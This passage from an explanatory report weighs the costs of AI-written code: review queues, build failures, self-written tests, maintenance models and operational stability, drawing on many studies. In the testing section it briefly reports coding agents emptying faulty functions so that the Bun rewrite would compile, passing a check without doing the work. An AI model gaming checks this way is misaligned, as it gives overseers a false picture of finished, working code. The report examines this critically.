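There is some evidence that better models lead to more commits. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits fell and then levelled off during the months of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change in the period studied, showed no such rise. But commits are an early stage of producing software, and the study does not report a similar rise in releases. Its estimates of developers' output end at the start of February 2026, before Opus 5 and the Fable models came out.

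## What does it cost to review and test the extra code?

Demirer and colleagues attribute the small rise in releases to the limited time people have for reviewing and releasing code. Public GitHub records don't show how companies spend that time. Two economists at Harvard, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, used private records from several hundred companies to find out.

### Hundreds of firms before and after adoption

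*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells companies software for tracking their engineers' work. Jellyfish combines staff lists, calendars, code repositories, task trackers such as Jira and records of AI use, so the researchers could follow work from the first commit to the finished task.

They measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues. An issue counts as resolved once the code is in operation, which happens after the pull request is merged. They also counted epics, which are whole projects or features.

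The method is again difference-in-differences, but it compares whole firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. This works only if the two groups would have developed alike without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that the date of adoption depends largely on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which should have little to do with its growth. But a firm that expects a busy year might speed up approval, and the estimated effect of the agents would then include some growth that would have happened anyway.

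The paper's sample has changed as more data came in. According to Jellyfish, a preliminary version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. The August 2026 version covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that the 14 November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), from the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same figures.

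| After a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

Assistants had much weaker effects. In the August version, they increased lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Neither version shows a clear effect of assistants on resolved issues.

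In the August version, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase in finished work from agents of more than 12%. In the version three months later, their best estimate was 13.7%. The most likely reason is that the newer data include five more months in which firms were learning to use agents and the agents were improving. But the set of firms also changed, and the result was borderline, meaning that chance could nearly account for it. Agents probably raised finished work a little by mid-2026, but the exact figure is uncertain.

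Counting issues would understate the gain if AI led teams to take on larger ones. Chen and Stratton checked for this by training a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and in the August version of their paper they found no sign that the issues had grown. Their estimates are averages over whole firms, including people who never used the tools, which is one reason they are lower than those of Demirer and colleagues.

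If the tools add $200 to the $10,000 a month that a developer costs, and the firm resolves 13.7% more issues with the same staff, the cost per issue falls by about 10%.

### A longer queue

Much of the extra code waits for review. In the November version, Woodruff reports that the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rises by 56.1% after a firm adopts agents. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself each take nearly 60% longer. Reviewers also leave 38.6% more comments on each change, and in the August version Woodruff reports that they send a larger share of changes back for revision.

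The review queue grows much longer when a team opens more pull requests and each one waits longer for approval. By Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, the average number of items waiting equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. If a team used to open ten pull requests a day and approval took a day, about ten were open at any moment. With 35.7% more pull requests and 56.1% longer waits, about 21 are open (10 × 1.357 × 1.561).

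Hiring more reviewers would not shorten review time quickly. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, so a firm's review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of its system. Most of the firms (79.1%) have bought AI review tools, but people still do most of the reviewing.

Firms have responded by moving labour from coding to review. Woodruff reports the researchers' estimates of 22.7% less labour on coding and 43.4% more on review. Suppose a team needs 110 hours of coding and 50 of review for every ten issues, the ratio in the Microsoft survey by Kumar and colleagues. After adopting agents, it spends 85 hours coding and 72 reviewing, and resolves 11.4 issues. Coding time per issue drops from 11 hours to 7.5, while review time rises from 5 hours to 6.3. The total falls 14%, from 16 hours to 13.8. The extra review time offsets about a third of the coding time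 saved on each issue.

The extra reading may be worth the money. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, and the estimate was a very slight fall. After reading the paper, Woodruff, who writes about software design, withdrew his claims, made two days before his article, that most teams respond to a flood of code by approving it unread and that what they ship breaks more often. He now argues that reviewers are catching faulty work and sending it back, so the bottleneck protects quality. He still cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is a poor measure of outages, on which the paper has no data.

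In the August version, Chen and Stratton also estimated that agents had close to zero effect on a firm's total employment, as recorded on LinkedIn, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. For engineers alone, the estimate was near zero but much less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% remained possible. The average firm had therefore not clearly reduced its workforce despite the time saved on coding, and whatever it gained came as extra output.

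The November version ends with a simulation of the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. With the same staff and pay, the labour cost per unit would fall by 37% in the slow case and 77% in the fast one. Amdahl's law gives the same limit as the slow case if writing code becomes free after making up about 37% of the total cost, which is close to the 30% used earlier.

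These are model results, not forecasts that anyone can check yet. The gap between them is still an estimate of what faster review is worth, and Woodruff worries about how companies will try to capture that value. A firm can shorten review by making changes smaller and easier to understand, or by approving more of them without reviewing them properly. The two would look the same on a manager's dashboard for months.

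### A company that read less

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software business whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers could use as much AI as they liked. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Output came close to the target in the tenth month. Across the company, output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. On cautious assumptions, developers' own use of AI explains an increase of about 1.5 times. The researchers cannot tell how much of the rest came from AI, for example through better models that became available to everyone at once. Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold, not counting one of the two tools.

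The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. The table applies the human review percentages to every 100 pull requests the company used to receive.

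| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person, without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person looked at grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

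He and colleagues also compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging and drew 9% more comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. The extra burden fell more on the reviewer than on the author.

The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they add that such measures miss slow damage, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Having fewer people read the code also leaves fewer people able to notice problems in it.

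This is a single company with unusually favourable conditions, and its target rewarded merged changes, which may have encouraged quick approval. The 655 firms are better evidence of what companies usually do, though open-source projects may resemble the single company more. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. Reviews changed in the same way in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. But developers there may have been using AI tools that left no trace, so AI could be part of that trend.

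### Reviewing 3.52 million changes

The largest study of how reviewers treat AI-written code, *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), covers one company for a year. The researchers don't name the company, but they work at Google and describe a business with products that billions of people use every day. LeadDev's press report on the study, *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), called it a large unnamed technology company.

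As developers worked, the company's tools recorded which characters came from AI and which a person had typed. Most other studies have to guess this afterwards. Between April 2025 and April 2026 the company accepted 3.52 million changes in all languages, and the AI-written share of the code whose origin the tools could identify rose from 29% to 69%. Tran and colleagues focused their quality comparison on C++, which many companies use where speed matters.

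Changes written mainly by AI received 1.92 times as many blocking threads, which are discussions the author must settle before the change can be merged. They also received 1.39 times as many comments overall and took 1.19 times as long to merge.

These ratios make no allowance for size, and the AI-written changes were much bigger. The median one altered 89 lines in three files, compared with 33 lines in two files for human-written ones. A change that is 2.7 times as long and gets 1.92 times as many objections gets fewer per line. The company described by He and colleagues gives a better idea of the difference between changes of equal size, which is far smaller, at 9% more comments and 20% more time. The raw ratio still matters for the total cost of review, because agents tend to produce large changes and somebody has to review them at that size.

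Large changes may also get a worse review. Brodzinski's *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* reports, from one firm's own records, that the average pull request grew from 232 lines to 817, and the median from 66 to 210. The firm now catches fewer bugs. Brodzinski cites a Cisco study that recommends keeping changes under 200 lines, because reviewers start to overlook problems in longer ones. Fewer objections per line can therefore mean either that the code is cleaner or that tired reviewers are missing problems.

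Tran and colleagues also used the company's automatic checks to assess quality. AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, but the company reversed them about 0.9 times as often after they were merged. Static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running it, produced slightly fewer warnings about correctness and safety for AI-written code, but more about wasted work and tangled connections between files. Nearly all the warnings about tangled connections came from two simple checks on how C++ files refer to one another.

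A tool can catch problems like these before a colleague sees the code. In a small experiment, Tran and colleagues asked an agent to rewrite 50 functions and told it which kinds of waste to avoid. Relevant warnings per function fell 11%, from 1.26 to 1.12. They conclude that the weaknesses come largely from how companies set up their tools, and that better instructions can reduce them. Kelly Blincoe, a software engineering researcher, told LeadDev that she expects AI-written code to keep improving but thinks its fit with the rest of a system will remain a problem. The experiment can't test her view, because a single function is too small to show whether a change suits the system around it.

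Some of the cost comes after review. Functions written mostly by AI came to use about 5% more computing power and 8% more memory than comparable human-written ones, relative to each group's starting level.

### Failed builds

A change also has to pass continuous integration. CircleCI, which provides this service, publishes figures on how often its customers' builds succeed. It reports feature branches, where developers try out their changes, separately from the main branch, the shared code that releases come from.

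CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (February 2026) found that the median team ran 15% more builds on feature branches than a year earlier and 7% fewer on the main branch. The top tenth of teams ran almost 50% more on feature branches but only about 1% more on the main branch. On the main branch, 70.8% of runs succeeded, which CircleCI called the lowest rate in more than five years and which is below the 90% it recommends.

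The figures had improved slightly by the summer. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) found that activity was level with the year before on the main branch and 7.7% higher on feature branches. The success rate had risen to 76.7%, though CircleCI says it was in the mid-80s in 2023 and 2024.

A failed run costs little in machine time, but someone usually has to find out what went wrong. If each failure takes a hypothetical half hour at $100 an hour, and every run has the same chance of success, then at a 70.8% success rate a change needs 1/0.708, or about 1.41, runs on average. The 0.41 failures cost about $21 per successful change. At 76.7% they cost about $15, and at 85% about $9. The difference is a few dollars per change, which is less than the cost of a reviewer's time but more than the $2 of tokens in the earlier example.

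CircleCI blames AI-written code for the failures, but its figures can't show that because they don't separate AI-written changes from those written by people. CircleCI also sells the kind of testing it says teams need. Its explanation does fit Tran and colleagues' finding that AI-written C++ fails to build about 1.3 times as often.

Fewer runs on the main branch need not mean less software, either. If agents make each change larger, as they did at the companies described by He and by Brodzinski, a team can merge fewer changes and still add as much code. The February report also claims that the top 5% of teams have solved the problem, citing 26% growth in their activity on the main branch. Bowley questions this claim in *More code, less delivery*. The average run in that group lasted six seconds, hardly enough time to build and test a serious program, so some of these teams may be doing something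 quite different from shipping software faster.

### Tests that share the code's mistakes

An agent can write its own tests, which seems to make testing nearly free. These tests do catch some errors. If an agent means to add two numbers but writes a function that subtracts them, a test that checks whether 2 + 3 returns 5 will fail, and the agent can fix the code.

Tests written by an agent are much less useful when the agent has misunderstood the task. Suppose an online shop's invoice must show 20% tax, calculated on the total and then rounded to the nearest cent. A customer buys three items at $1.02 each. The total is $3.06 and the tax is $0.612, or 61 cents. An agent that assumes the shop rounds the tax on each item gets 20 cents three times, or 60 cents. If the same agent writes the test, it will expect 60 cents. The code passes, and every invoice with such amounts is wrong. Running the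 test again doesn't help, because the expected answer is wrong.

The value of a test therefore depends on how independent it is of the code. Suppose that an agent misunderstands one task in ten, that whoever writes the tests does so equally often, and that a mistaken test always agrees with mistaken code. If *p* is the chance of a misunderstanding and *c* is the correlation between the two, the chance that a mistake gets through is

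*p*² + *c* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.1 and fully independent tests (*c* = 0), one change in 100 goes through with an undetected mistake. If the tests share every misunderstanding (*c* = 1), ten in 100 do, and at *c* = 0.5 the average is 5.5. The true figure for independent tests would probably be below one in 100, because separate people rarely make exactly the same mistake. The figure for a second agent that reads the same ambiguous request may well be somewhere between one and ten.

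Agents can also pass a check without doing the work, as some did when they emptied faulty functions to make the Bun rewrite compile. Bun's existing tests could expose such shortcuts. A company that asks an agent to write a new feature and its tests together has no such protection, unless somebody separately writes down the results the code should produce.

In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 125 respondents (62.5%) said they checked AI-written changes more deeply, for example by examining the tests, running the code themselves or looking for unusual cases, because such code can look clean and still be wrong. One wrote, "I now routinely run AI changes locally and inspect the tests myself". Reviewers objected less to AI authorship than to large changes that nobody had checked or could explain, which left reviewers to do the preparation themselves.

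Using agents may still lead to more tests. Awan found small but consistent improvements on all three measures of testing after developers began working with agents. The extra tests are useful if people decide what results the tests should check for; otherwise, they give reviewers more to read and provide partly false reassurance.

### Passing tests is not enough

Even good, independent tests check only what a program does. Maintainers also care whether a change is simple, follows the project's conventions and avoids breaking things that the tests don't cover. A change can pass every test and still duplicate an existing function, or alter twenty files when two would be enough.

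METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines how often code that passes a project's tests is good enough to merge. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects that counts an AI's solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR asked maintainers of the projects to judge passing solutions written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for variation in maintainers' decisions. An agent that scored 60% on the tests would therefore have produced acceptable changes for only about 30% of the problems.

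METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human developer would. Findings from the company studied by He and colleagues support that caution. AI-written pull requests there were merged as often as others, after people had steered the agents and discussed the results. Turning a solution that passes the tests into one that a maintainer accepts is part of the cost of review, and test scores don't measure that work.

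Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainer's judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) argued that correct code had become the minimum and that the useful question was whether a maintainer would merge it. Each task gives an agent a copy of an open-source project and one problem to solve without help. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the next version graded each solution with tests the agent had not seen and a scoring guide written by a maintainer. The guide covers whether the change does what it should, whether it breaks anything else, whether it builds cleanly, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions. Hidden tests keep an agent from marking its own work, and the scoring guide covers much of what tests leave out.

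Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Even the top-scoring model therefore failed to meet the maintainers' standard about half the time.

The benchmark uses deliberately hard problems, so its results don't show how often companies reject everyday changes. Developers can also repair a near miss instead of discarding it. But someone still has to review every attempt to find the good ones. In the earlier example, each attempt took $2 of tokens and 15 minutes of a developer's time. Adding 15 minutes for a colleague's review brings the cost to $52 per attempt. If people keep 86.9% of the attempts, each accepted change costs about $60. If they keep 49.1%, it costs about $106, including about $4 for tokens.

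## Does AI-written code cost more to maintain?

A code change still costs money after it is merged, because someone has to maintain it. In May 2026 the software consultant James Shore argued in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* that whether AI pays off depends on this cost. He said a team that writes code twice as fast must halve the cost of maintaining it, and a team that writes three times as fast must cut that cost to a third. Otherwise, he wrote, the team is "trading a temporary speed boost for permanent indenture".

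### Shore's model, month by month

Shore assumes that each month spent writing code leads to ten days of maintenance over the following year and five days in every later year that the code exists. He counts only upkeep such as bug fixes, clean-up and updates, not new features. The figures are his guess at what a crowd of 50 developers might say, and he invites readers to substitute their own.

With 22 working days in a month, the share of a team's time left for new work is

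*v* = 1 − (10/12 × *A* + 5/12 × *B*) / 22

*A* is the code written in the previous 12 months and *B* is all older code, both measured in months of full-time writing without AI. In the first month there is nothing to maintain, so *v* is 1. In the second, maintaining one month's code takes 10/12 of a day, which leaves 96% of the team's time. Month 31 is the first in which maintenance takes more than half the team's time, as in Shore's chart.

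Now suppose AI doubles the speed of writing new code from month 37. The team produces 2*v* of new work each month, and the code it has to maintain grows by the same amount. The table shows monthly output as a percentage of what a team with nothing to maintain would write without AI. The last two columns each change one assumption about maintenance.

| Month | No AI | Writing twice as fast | Same, but AI-written code needs twice the upkeep | Same, but AI also halves the time all upkeep takes |
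|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 37 | 45 | 90 | 90 | 145 |
| 42 | 42 | 70 | 47 | 124 |
| 48 | 38 | 52 | 25 | 104 |
| 56 | 34 | 45 | 27 | 92 |
| 72 | 27 | 30 | 14 | 72 |
| 85 | 22 | 22 | 9 | 59 |

If AI speeds up only the writing of code, output drops by two to five points a month during the first year. In month 56, the twentieth with AI, the team produces less than it did just before it adopted the tool. In month 85, it falls slightly behind a team that never used AI. Shore's chart shows these events at months 55 and 86. If AI-written code also needs twice the upkeep, the gain disappears within about half a year.

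The "permanent indenture" is less severe than it sounds if AI-written code needs only ordinary upkeep. Over the 48 months before the two lines cross, the team with AI builds about 36% more new software in total, which is far less than double but still a gain before the cost of tokens.

The last column reverses Shore's conclusion. If AI speeds up maintenance as much as writing, the team using AI still produces 2.7 times as much in month 85 as the team without it. Shore mentions this possibility in a postscript, and the maintenance speedup matters more than any other number in the model. The original estimate of upkeep also matters a lot. When Shore halves it, a team without AI is spending half its time on maintenance after 68 months instead of 31.

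Shore's estimate may be too high. In his model, a team spends 54% of its time on maintenance when a project is three years old, while developers in Sonar's survey spent about a third of their week on it, even in large organisations. Shore says the teams he advised were not quite as badly off as his graph shows, perhaps because they left bugs unfixed, hired more people or started over.

In a follow-up essay, *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, Shore gives an example in which the cost of a day of new work falls from $1,678 to $1,059 when a team adopts AI. The cost returns to the level without AI in about nine months and is nearly twice that level by the tenth year. The conclusions of both essays depend on how much maintenance AI-written code needs, which researchers have tried to measure in several ways.

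### Problems left in AI-written commits

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) has the largest count of problems. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues searched GitHub for commits that an AI tool had signed, for example as co-author, in projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). They kept 302,579 commits made with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 projects. For each commit, they ran static analysis on the code before and after it, attributed any new warning on a changed line to the commit, and checked whether the problem was still there in the project's latest version.

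The commits introduced 484,366 problems. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which are minor design flaws such as unused variables or code that ignores every error. Another 6% were mistakes that can make a program fail, and the rest were security problems. About 22.7% of the problems the researchers could track were still present. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites slightly different figures, including 304,362 commits and 24.2% still present, which match an earlier version of the study.

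Of the commits, 91% introduced no problems, and the rest introduced an average of 17.5 each. The share of problems still present was about the same for those more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%), which suggests that developers fix most problems early or not at all. If each remaining problem took 15 minutes to fix, at the $100 an hour used earlier, clearing them all would cost about $9 per commit, though nobody would bother to fix many of them.

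Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written code with human code, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace and they could not reliably identify purely human commits. The study therefore can't show that AI-written code is worse. It found that AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but added more serious problems than they removed. Hand checks suggested that about 14% of the reported problems were false alarms.

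### Projects that adopted Cursor or agents

Two studies compared whole projects before and after they adopted an AI tool, again using difference-in-differences. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 matched projects that had no such file. For each month, it measured commits, lines added and two totals from the code analysis tool SonarQube: warnings and a complexity score, which rises with nested loops and conditions that make code harder to follow.

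*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used the same method to study agents that open their own pull requests, including Codex, Claude Code, Copilot's agent and Devin. Most of the projects adopted these agents in mid-2025. The paper analysed projects that already used an AI code editor separately from those that showed no sign of using one.

| Change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
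|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 806 | 401 | 117 |
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

\* Could be due to chance.

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. Agents gave a lasting boost only to projects that had not already used an AI editor.

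The warnings and complexity scores are totals for a whole project, so they rise as it grows. After He and colleagues adjusted for the amount of code, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, and complexity was only 9% higher. Most of the extra upkeep therefore came from more code rather than worse code. This is closer to the third column of the first table than to the fourth.

He and colleagues also estimated how much complexity slows a project down later. By their coefficients, the measured 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines a project adds by about 22%, but complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the whole gain from Cursor. They think the gain faded partly because some developers tried the tool, became frustrated and gave up.

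Neither study compares AI-written code with human code directly. The comparison projects may have used AI without leaving a trace, and a settings file does not show how much anyone used Cursor. Agarwal and colleagues found that some projects' quality measures had diverged from those of their matched projects before they adopted agents, so the agents may not have caused all the difference. Both studies cover open-source projects and tools from 2024 and 2025.

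### Is AI-written code harder to change?

More warnings matter to a budget only if they slow later work. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, almost all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others were then randomly assigned one of the resulting programs and had to extend it without AI.

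The second group took about as long on code that others had written with AI as on code written without it, and the quality of their work did not clearly differ. This is the most direct evidence on how AI-assisted code affects the next developer. But the experiment took place in late 2024, mostly before agents, and tested one modest task soon after the first group had finished, so it can't show what happens after years of changes.

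*Will It Survive?* (2026) tested whether agents write disposable code that people soon replace, by following the lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source projects. By the end of 2025, developers or agents had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the lines written by people. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) then repeated their analysis in 88 ways. The result held up well for agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, whose code tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works alone, the result depended on the method, and its code probably lasted about as long as human code.

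Code that lasts isn't necessarily good, since people may leave code alone if they don't understand it or never use it. Rahman and colleagues also describe studies whose results conflict with theirs. In one, agents' code lasted about as long as human code but received 49% more corrective changes. In another, agents' pull requests were more likely to need a bug fix within 30 days. Chen and Stratton, however, found no clear change in bug reports per developer. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that, for three agents, AI-written commits came immediately before bug fixes less often than chance would predict.

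The next developer to work on AI-written code is increasingly another agent. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and ran each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code that the same agent had produced in the earlier steps. They used five coding systems, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

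Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers'. If the result also had to pass all tests from earlier steps, their success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. Nearly all of this came from earlier mistakes. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's earlier code already failed some of those tests, which the agent had never seen, and agents almost never fixed these failures. When the earlier code passed all the tests, agents did as well on their own code as on the developers'.

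These results suggest that undetected errors are the main maintenance cost of agents' code, and that companies could avoid much of that cost with good independent tests. But the projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found a larger effect with four leading agents, whose success rates dropped by up to 13.1% when they built on agents' code. Traditional measures of maintainability mostly failed to explain the drop, but subtler differences, such as how the code checked its input and handled errors, explained it better. Pan and colleagues also found that none of six properties of an agent's change, including its complexity, predicted when it would hinder the next task. The warnings and complexity scores in the studies of projects may therefore be poor guides to what agents will find difficult.

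Changing the same code repeatedly may be a harder test. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents extended their own programs several times, and no setup completed every step of any problem. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 Python projects and scored twice as high on a measure of structural decay. Better instructions reduced the initial decay by up to 62% but did not stop the code from getting worse with each change.

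### Clean-up, rewriting and better models

Justin Duke, who runs the newsletter company Buttondown, replied to Shore in *Just aim the cannon correctly*. He agrees that maintenance costs build up, but he has spent most of his AI time in 2026 reducing them. His agents have helped him remove unneeded third-party components, speed up everyday development work and diagnose faults. He calls the return "outsized" but gives no figures. He also says that agents rarely advise against building a feature. When a feature takes an afternoon instead of a week, a company is more likely to approve it, and then has to maintain it.

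The evidence for this reply is partial. In Liu and colleagues' large-scale study, AI-written commits removed only slightly more minor flaws than they added. For larger maintenance jobs, the best evidence is the Bun rewrite, a single case with an unusually good test suite. Neither result shows how much AI reduces a typical team's total maintenance time, the assumption that reversed Shore's conclusion.

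Others argue that cheap code needs no maintenance because a team can discard it and have an agent rewrite it. The team would maintain the specification and tests instead. Schieferdecker describes part of this change, in which specifications become the lasting reference for agents and code becomes an intermediate product.

Shore assumes that code needs ten days of upkeep in its first year and five in each later year. Replacing old code with new code of the same kind would therefore add five days of work, even if the rewrite itself were free. Suppose the new version needs only a fraction *s* of the normal upkeep for its age. Over *n* years it needs 5*s*(*n* + 1) days, compared with 5*n* for the old code, so a free rewrite saves work if *s* is below *n*/(*n* + 1). The new version must need less than half the normal upkeep if the program has one year left, and less than five-sixths if it has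 five. A rewrite must therefore remove a lasting source of work, as Sumner hoped to do by moving Bun to Rust.

Rewriting also risks losing behaviour that users depend on. Even the Bun rewrite broke some things that its tests did not catch, and the agents that Pan and colleagues tested often missed requirements that no visible test covered. The record of real projects, at least up to the end of 2025, also does not show agents' code being replaced unusually fast. The argument for rewriting is strongest for small personal tools, because their only user can tell at once whether the new version still works.

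There are some hints that newer models may also write code that is easier to maintain. In the data that Rahman and colleagues used, Devin's code lasted about as long as human code overall, but longer when it was merged after mid-May 2025. That difference could also come from the kind of work people gave Devin. None of these studies follows successive models on the same maintenance tasks, and the project studies end before the models of late 2026. Pan and colleagues found that the problem had not disappeared by October 2026, though they did not test the strongest models.

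### When nobody understands the code

Code can be clean and pass every test but still be expensive to maintain because nobody on the team knows how it works. In Tech Lead Journal's *From Technical Debt to Triple Debt*, the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey describes not only technical debt in the code but also cognitive debt, the team's loss of understanding, and intent debt, the loss of the reasons behind past decisions. Developers learn how code works by writing it, but when an agent writes it, understanding it takes separate effort, which is easy to skip.

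Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* quotes an engineer whose features, written with Claude Code, crashed his company's product twice. His boss threatened to fire him if it happened again. He said code you didn't write is "famously hard" to understand, so careful review becomes easy to neglect when everyone is trying to go faster. This is one person's experience, but people also reviewed a shrinking share of changes at the company that set out to double its merged pull requests.

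The experiment by Borg and colleagues could not detect this cost because everyone who extended the programs was new to them, whether or not the original author had used AI. In a real team, the person maintaining handwritten code often wrote it and remembers it, while the person maintaining AI-written code often approved it without reading it closely.

If reading an agent's change properly takes 15 minutes and working it out from scratch during a later repair takes three hours, skipping the reading saves time only if fewer than one change in 12 needs such a repair. At one in six, with developer time at $100 an hour, each skipped reading saves $25 but later costs an average of $50. If an agent could explain the code well enough to cut the three hours to one, the limit would rise to one in four, but the developer would have to be able to tell when the explanation was wrong.

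## What does AI-written code cost once it is running?

Besides maintaining the code, a company has to keep the program working for its users, which costs money even in months when nobody changes the code.

### What operating software involves

At the online shop, monitoring tools record how quickly pages load, how many requests fail and whether orders are going through. They send an alert when a figure leaves its normal range. Customers of New Relic, which sells such tools, handled 2.2 billion alerts in 2025, and nearly a billion came from software in live use (New Relic, 2026).

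Someone has to respond to serious alerts at any hour. A week has 168 hours and a developer works about 40 of them, so developers take turns being on call. If nobody should be on call more than one week in six, the shop needs six people who know the system well enough to repair it, however little code they write. If the shop promises to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for only 43 minutes a month, which may be less time than it takes to wake someone up and find the cause.

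When software fails, the person on call may undo the latest change, restart a server or write a fix, and the team then works out how to prevent a repeat. New Relic, which sells tools for dealing with disruptions, says engineers spend 33% of their time on them. That figure is high. In Microsoft's survey of its own developers, debugging of every kind took only 9% of the week, though the two figures don't cover quite the same work.

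A shop's server bill depends on how many users the program has and how much work it does for each. If a whole program used 5–8% more computing power and memory, as the AI-written functions in Tran and colleagues' study did, a shop that pays $10,000 a month for servers would pay $500–800 more a month, about what AI tools cost for three or four developers.

### Faster but less stable delivery

The best-known survey on how companies deliver software comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group at Google. DORA distinguishes between throughput (roughly, how quickly and often a team gets changes to its users) and stability (roughly, how rarely those changes cause failures the team has to repair).

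In 2024, DORA found that every 25-percentage-point increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, according to Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools*. DORA's 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). It linked AI use to higher throughput, but DORA still concluded that AI adoption is "currently associated with increasing instability", as quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk (2025).

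DORA compares people who are alike in other respects but use AI to different degrees, and relies on their own answers. A company in a hurry may push its staff to use AI and also break things more often, so the survey can't show that AI causes the failures. The effects are also hard to convert into money. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the 2025 survey measured them in standard deviations, which describe a change relative to how much respondents differ. Jennifer Riggins, a journalist who covers software teams, notes in an interview with Coelho (2026), *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, that 61% of the developers had never used an agent. The results therefore mostly describe assistants.

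DORA announced around the start of September that it would not run its survey in 2026, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026). It did publish a model for calculating the return on AI spending. In that model, the share of changes that cause a failure in production, called the change failure rate, rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026). DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports that many companies' rates now swing by three percentage points in either direction around a benchmark of 4%. DX thinks AI has amplified these swings but did not create them.

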